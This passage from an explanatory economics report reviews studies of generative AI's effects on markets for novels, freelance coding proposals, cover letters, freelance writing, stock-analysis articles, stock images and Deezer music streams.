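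They also looked for traces of existing books in the bestsellers. They measured the share of each novel made up of phrases of five or more words that occur in at most five other books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning AI-heavy novels, 37.2% in the top novels without AI text and 19.1% in books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. AI-heavy bestsellers with more of these phrases earned more. The measure doesn't show that anybody copied a particular book, and the modest gap between the two groups of bestsellers suggests that such phrases are common in popular fiction even without AI text.

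A plaintiff would also have to link the harm to the defendant's copying. In a 2025 survey that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 85% of authors who used AI used OpenAI's ChatGPT, so it would be hard to blame Meta's models for most of the new books. A court might also ask whether a model trained only on licensed books would have flooded the market just as much.

Chhabria thought famous authors might lose nothing, but AI-generated books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". Neither study tests this directly. Doing so would require comparing sales of first novels by human authors before and after 2023, in genres that AI text reached early and those it reached late.

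## Hiring, freelance writing, investment articles, images and music

Employers and investors have more reason than e-book readers to look for quality and to pay for it. A reader who picks a dull e-book loses a few dollars and an evening, but an employer who hires the wrong programmer, or an investor who acts on a careless article, can lose much more.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a bid, the price they want for the work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications made between January 2021 and July 2024 for about 61,000 coding jobs on the site, with budgets of $30 to $250. It split the data at 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

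A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on tailoring, such as whether the applicant had understood the purpose of the task. The rest covered grammar, tone, skills and experience. A proposal that repeated one of the worker's earlier ones almost word for word got no points for tailoring.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how an employer's choice depended on this score, the bid, the worker's reputation and country, and when the worker applied. Before ChatGPT, one more point raised an application's appeal by 0.0967 on the model's scale, and one more dollar on the bid lowered it by 0.0105. A point was worth 0.0967 ÷ 0.0105, or about $9.21. A proposal scoring one standard deviation higher was worth $25.67, nearly a quarter of the average winning bid of $113, so its writer could ask $25 more than an otherwise identical rival and still have a slightly better chance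 of getting the job.

Galdin and Silbert separated the score into two parts, tailoring and everything else, which included clear English. Employers would pay a lot for tailoring but no detectable amount for the rest.

The table compares the period before ChatGPT with March to July 2024. The values per point are calculated from the published estimates.

| | Before ChatGPT | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
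| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of one more point | $9.21 | $3.30 |
| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job, per point | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |

The value of an extra point fell by 64%, but the value of an extra standard deviation fell by only 42%, because scores had become more spread out. Employers could still see which proposals were tailored, but tailoring no longer predicted who would do the job well.

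A tailored proposal had predicted good work because it took time to write. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, and those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work in 2024, but employers can't see how long a worker spent.

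The figures for completed work cover only people who were hired, 8,185 before ChatGPT and 1,659 in 2024. Employers may have hired some people with weak proposals for other good reasons, which would make proposals look less informative than they were. That problem affects both periods, so it doesn't easily explain the change.

### Simulating a market without proposals

Language models changed more than proposals. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and employers may have wanted different work done. To isolate the loss of information, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market, based on Spence's idea of a costly signal, and then removed the proposals from it:

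1. They inferred each worker's costs from her bid. An extra dollar lowers her chance of getting the job by roughly 1%. If her profit would be $100, that 1% costs her as much as the extra dollar gains her, so she has no reason to change her bid. A worker who bids $150 would therefore accept about $50. (The average in the full model is $46.)
2. They inferred her ability from the time she spent on the proposal. The model assumes that effort costs able workers less. If two workers stand to gain equally from a job and one puts more effort into applying, the model treats her as abler.
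3. They estimated what employers could learn. Ability and proposal scores had a correlation of 0.55, while reputation, country and time of application together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers valued one standard deviation of ability at $52.
4. They made proposals uninformative. Employers had to judge workers by the other details, and workers chose new bids to suit.

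In this simulation, the most able fifth of workers got jobs 19% less often, and the least able fifth got them 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't easily compete on price. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost had the largest drop, getting jobs 24% less often.

Employers ended up less than 1% better off, because lower wages made up for worse work. Workers lost 4%. So a buyer who values ability highly can have little reason to pay for a new way of finding it, even after they stop getting it.

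The percentages depend heavily on the second step, because nobody tested the workers' ability. The simulation also assumes that proposals carry no information. Employers in 2024 still valued a better proposal at $14.85, so the real effect of lost information was probably smaller. The model leaves out the future value of a good review, which is probably why it shows more than a quarter of workers willing to pay to get the job.

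These employers were buying code, so the writing was only evidence about the programmer. For a client hiring a copywriter, the proposal is also a sample of the product. If an AI-generated proposal reads well enough, she may conclude that she doesn't need a copywriter.

### Cover letters with and without AI

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used 5 million cover letters for programming and internet marketing jobs to study the same site's writing tool. The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared those workers with everyone else before and after the tool appeared.

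Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations, and workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most. It also seems to have raised the chance of a callback, meaning that an employer started a private conversation, by 3.6 percentage points from an average of 7%. That estimate is uncertain, and the benefit faded after two months.

Workers wrote only 17% of letters with the tool, but it made tailoring a weaker signal for everyone. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Some of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Employers relied a little more on past reviews, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 5%. Galdin and Silbert found a much larger shift towards reputation. Either way, talented workers who have no reviews yet have fewer ways to show their ability.

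Workers still benefited from editing the tool's drafts. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing a draft, her chance of an offer rose by 0.31 percentage points, about half the average chance for such letters. Most workers submitted the draft almost unchanged.

Dutch experiments tested what happens when employers know who used AI. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, had 137 students write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Half could use ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know this, rated the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and again the weaker applicants gained most.

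However, the students with ChatGPT were no more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT mainly improved the standard parts of a letter, such as the introduction, while recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked it for help explaining why they wanted the job, without much success. It removed 39% of grammatical errors but used longer words, so the letters seemed no clearer. The students used GPT-3.5, and a 2026 model might do better.

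In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of these letters. Telling them which applicants had used ChatGPT did not change their ratings on average, but it raised their ratings of the best letters written without ChatGPT and made them more likely to want to interview the writers. Recruiters who weren't told identified AI use no better than chance, so good human writers benefited only when recruiters were told who had used it.

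The second experiment is weaker evidence about money than the Freelancer.com data because the recruiters weren't filling real jobs or paying anyone's salary. The registered plan, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs* (Abbas Nejad, 2024), describes it as an online lab study with recruiters from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants.

### Pay for freelance writers

Clients who commission articles, translations or advertising copy are buying the writing itself. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) reports that early studies of online freelancing found generative AI had the largest effects on writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate. In one of those studies, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs that writers got each month fell by about 2% and their earnings fell by about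 5%, compared with freelancers in fields less exposed to AI. Their average pay per job therefore fell by about 3%.

Freelancers with the strongest records lost at least as much as the others, and there were signs that they lost more. One possible reason, based on Mussa and Rosen's model, is that once adequate text is nearly free, a $300 writer has to justify her whole fee, not just the extra $200 she charges compared with a $100 writer.

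This and the finding that reputation became more valuable on Freelancer.com can both hold. Reputation affects which applicant gets a job, while language models affect how many jobs clients post and what they pay. A highly rated writer could therefore win a larger share of the remaining work and still earn less. The results may also differ because the two sites' data cover different trades.

A later study by Ole Teutloff and colleagues, *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), found much larger effects. Demand for skills that a language model could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend. Jobs lasting one to three weeks declined most. The study measured demand through job posts, which don't show whether clients were satisfied with the generated text they used instead.

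These researchers all judged freelancers by their records on Upwork, which partly reflect how long someone has worked there, rather than by grading their writing. The best writers may also have taken regular clients off the site, in which case their drop in Upwork earnings would overstate their real losses.

### Articles that readers invest on

Seeking Alpha is a website where contributors publish articles about stocks. Many of its readers can afford to pay for good advice. The average user has a household income of $321,000 and $1.5 million to invest, according to company material cited in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

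Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou's study of about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha. AI detectors flagged 1.6% of articles at first and 13.5% at the peak. The share fell steeply after the site banned AI-written articles in 2023.

The researchers measured readers' response by comparing trading in a company's shares during the ten minutes before and after an article appeared. Trading rose by 15.6% after human articles and by 8.0% after AI ones. AI articles also attracted fewer comments, and the site's editors chose them less often as "Editor's Picks". The market reacted more strongly to AI articles by contributors with at least 18 months' experience on the site than to those by people who joined just after ChatGPT's release. Readers may have noticed better analysis or trusted names they knew.

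Hirshleifer and colleagues found that very optimistic AI articles preceded a share-price gain of 0.35% over the following week, or $3.50 on a $1,000 investment before trading costs, and the gain didn't later reverse. The tone of other articles didn't predict returns.

These findings may describe the same behaviour. When readers act on a useful article at once, the price moves immediately and little is left to predict, so an article can forecast returns because readers undervalued it. Contributors were 22% more likely to use AI when writing about a company they hadn't covered in the past six months, and they used it more for companies with little news coverage. Prices of these neglected shares may adjust slowly whoever writes about them.

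Trading volume is therefore a doubtful measure of an article's quality. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with no review before publication, Hirshleifer and colleagues found that AI posts preceded unusually heavy trading, larger price swings and more lottery-like jumps, but few people would take these as signs of better posts. *Influence and Predictive Value of Seeking Alpha Articles* (2024) also reports that in-depth articles gave more valuable advice over the medium and long term but seemed to draw a weaker immediate reaction. Articles had more influence when they were easier to read and had features readers could notice without reading the text.

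Seeking Alpha pays contributors a fixed sum for each article, plus an amount based on views by paying subscribers. Careful analysis therefore earns more only if it attracts more views. Contributors who adopted AI published 33% more articles than those who didn't. With that increase, a contributor earns more overall unless her average pay per article falls by more than 25%.

Readers also benefited from the extra articles. At the peak of AI use, the share of companies with any coverage on the site rose from about 40% to 47%, and it became easier to trade shares without moving the price. A mediocre report on a small company is worth more when nobody else has written about it. Seeking Alpha's editors, who review every article before publication, may also have kept out the worst AI-generated articles, so the result might not hold on a website without such review.

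### An image marketplace

Businesses, bloggers and journalists buy stock images to illustrate their work. Goldberg and Lam studied a large marketplace that charges the same for every image. Customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist gets a third of the price. With a $30 subscription for ten images, for example, the artist earns $1 each time a customer uses one of hers. A better image can therefore earn her more only by selling more often.

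In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images, except in its sections for brand images, where it feared legal trouble. Goldberg and Lam used those sections as a comparison group. Their data covers 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms. The table shows the monthly changes from the seventh month onwards, relative to the brand sections. The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients, so they differ from some of the figures in the paper's introduction, such as the 39% rise in sales.

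| | All images | Images made without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists | +89% | −22% |
| New images that sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

Customers bought more images in total but fewer images made without AI. Supply grew faster than sales, much as it did in books. Before the change, about 24% of new images in these sections sold, so an artist who uploaded 100 images made without AI would have sold about 24. Afterwards she would have sold about 18, and at $1 each, her income would have fallen by a quarter. She might have made up the difference by uploading more, but the number of new images made without AI also fell.

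Goldberg and Lam report that quality rose. They trained software on images from before the change to predict whether an image would sell, using only the picture. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the software scored the sold image higher about 72% of the time. The average score of new images rose by about 1%, from 49.4. This is usage-based quality, since the score measures resemblance to pictures that used to sell. An image with a visible flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, could still score well.

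The scores of images made without AI also rose slightly, probably because weaker artists left. But the scores of the ones customers bought showed no clear change. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the influx of AI images made the best human work harder to find.

The evidence on variety is more direct. AI images differed more from the older stock, and the range of new images widened. Variety matters in this market because businesses prefer pictures their competitors haven't used. Production increased most in small sections on specialised subjects, where AI images nearly took over.

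Legal rules seem to have protected some artists. Anyone selling a picture of a person must provide that person's written consent, which may be harder to arrange for a generated face. In sections that mainly showed people, the number of new images made without AI fell by about 17%, compared with 23% in other sections.

### Songs that few people play

By contrast, AI music gets few streams on Deezer, a French streaming service. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but that they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, real listeners to AI music account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

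AI tracks could get few streams even if people liked them, because new tracks compete with decades of older ones. If tracks from the past two years received a tenth of all streams, and half of those tracks were AI-generated, the AI tracks would have a 5% share even if listeners liked them as much as other new music. Deezer also leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so most listeners will come across them only by searching or following a link.

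Listeners don't seem able to avoid AI music by ear. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. Someone guessing about each song separately would get all three right one time in eight, so the 3% success rate suggests that people tended to mistake the AI songs for human ones.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Yet 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and one track among hundreds doesn't show much enthusiasm for AI music. Even so, many people had apparently saved an AI song without knowing it.

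In the same survey, 80% wanted labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully generated tracks, and 61% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks from search results. The share of users who turn it on will be better evidence than the survey, but the switch will be free, so it won't show what they would pay for human music.

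### How filtering, disclosure and fraud affect the results

The two companies' rules could explain much of the difference between images and music:

| | Image marketplace | Deezer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | People and software screen images before sale | Software identifies AI tracks |
| Label | Artists must disclose AI use | Deezer adds a label |
| Finding AI work | Appears in searches unless the customer filters it out | Appears in searches but not in recommendations |
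| What the customer pays for | A set number of images | Unlimited listening |
| AI share of new work | 36% | Over 50% on peak days |

On the image marketplace, AI images had to pass a check for technical quality and originality before customers saw them, so the sales figures show demand only for screened AI images. Deezer's filtering works in the other direction, by keeping tracks from listeners who might have played them.

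Disclosure doesn't always put buyers off. In Goldberg and Lam's study, customers bought images that were clearly labelled as AI-generated. A business that needs a picture of a petrol station may not care who took it, though a listener may care a great deal about who is singing. Goldberg and Lam think clear labels help AI and other images sell alongside each other, but they couldn't test this because every AI image had to be labelled.

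Artists on the image marketplace also had little reason to lie about using AI. All images cost the same, so hiding it wouldn't raise the price, and the marketplace closes the accounts of artists it catches. If human-made images sold for more, artists would have a reason to lie, as writers would if certified books sold for more.

Fraud distorts the streaming figures most. An artist who bought her own images on the image marketplace would get back only a third of what she spent, but a subscriber to a streaming service can play unlimited songs for a fixed fee. An account that played two-minute tracks without a break would stream 21,600 of them in a month. At a third of a cent per stream, they would earn $72, several times the price of a typical subscription. Generated tracks make this fraud easier because a cheat can spread the plays over thousands of songs without drawing attention to any of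 them.

Streaming services generally divide a pool of money among the tracks people play, so undetected fraud takes income from other musicians. If fraudulent plays made up 2% of streams, those musicians would lose about 2% of their royalties, even if no real listener had heard an AI song. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. In July 2026 it also announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*).

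All of Deezer's figures depend on its own detector, which it also sells to other companies. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's claim that it filters 99.9% of AI music. But the detector can't count the tracks it misses, which stay in the recommendations and could attract far more listeners than the ones it catches.

Amazon neither visibly labeled AI-heavy novels nor excluded them from recommendations, and they reached about a fifth of sales in one large sample of genre fiction. Books differ too much from songs for that comparison to settle the question. Deezer could learn more by restoring AI tracks to the recommendations of some randomly chosen users, showing labels to half of them, and comparing how often each group played the tracks to the end.
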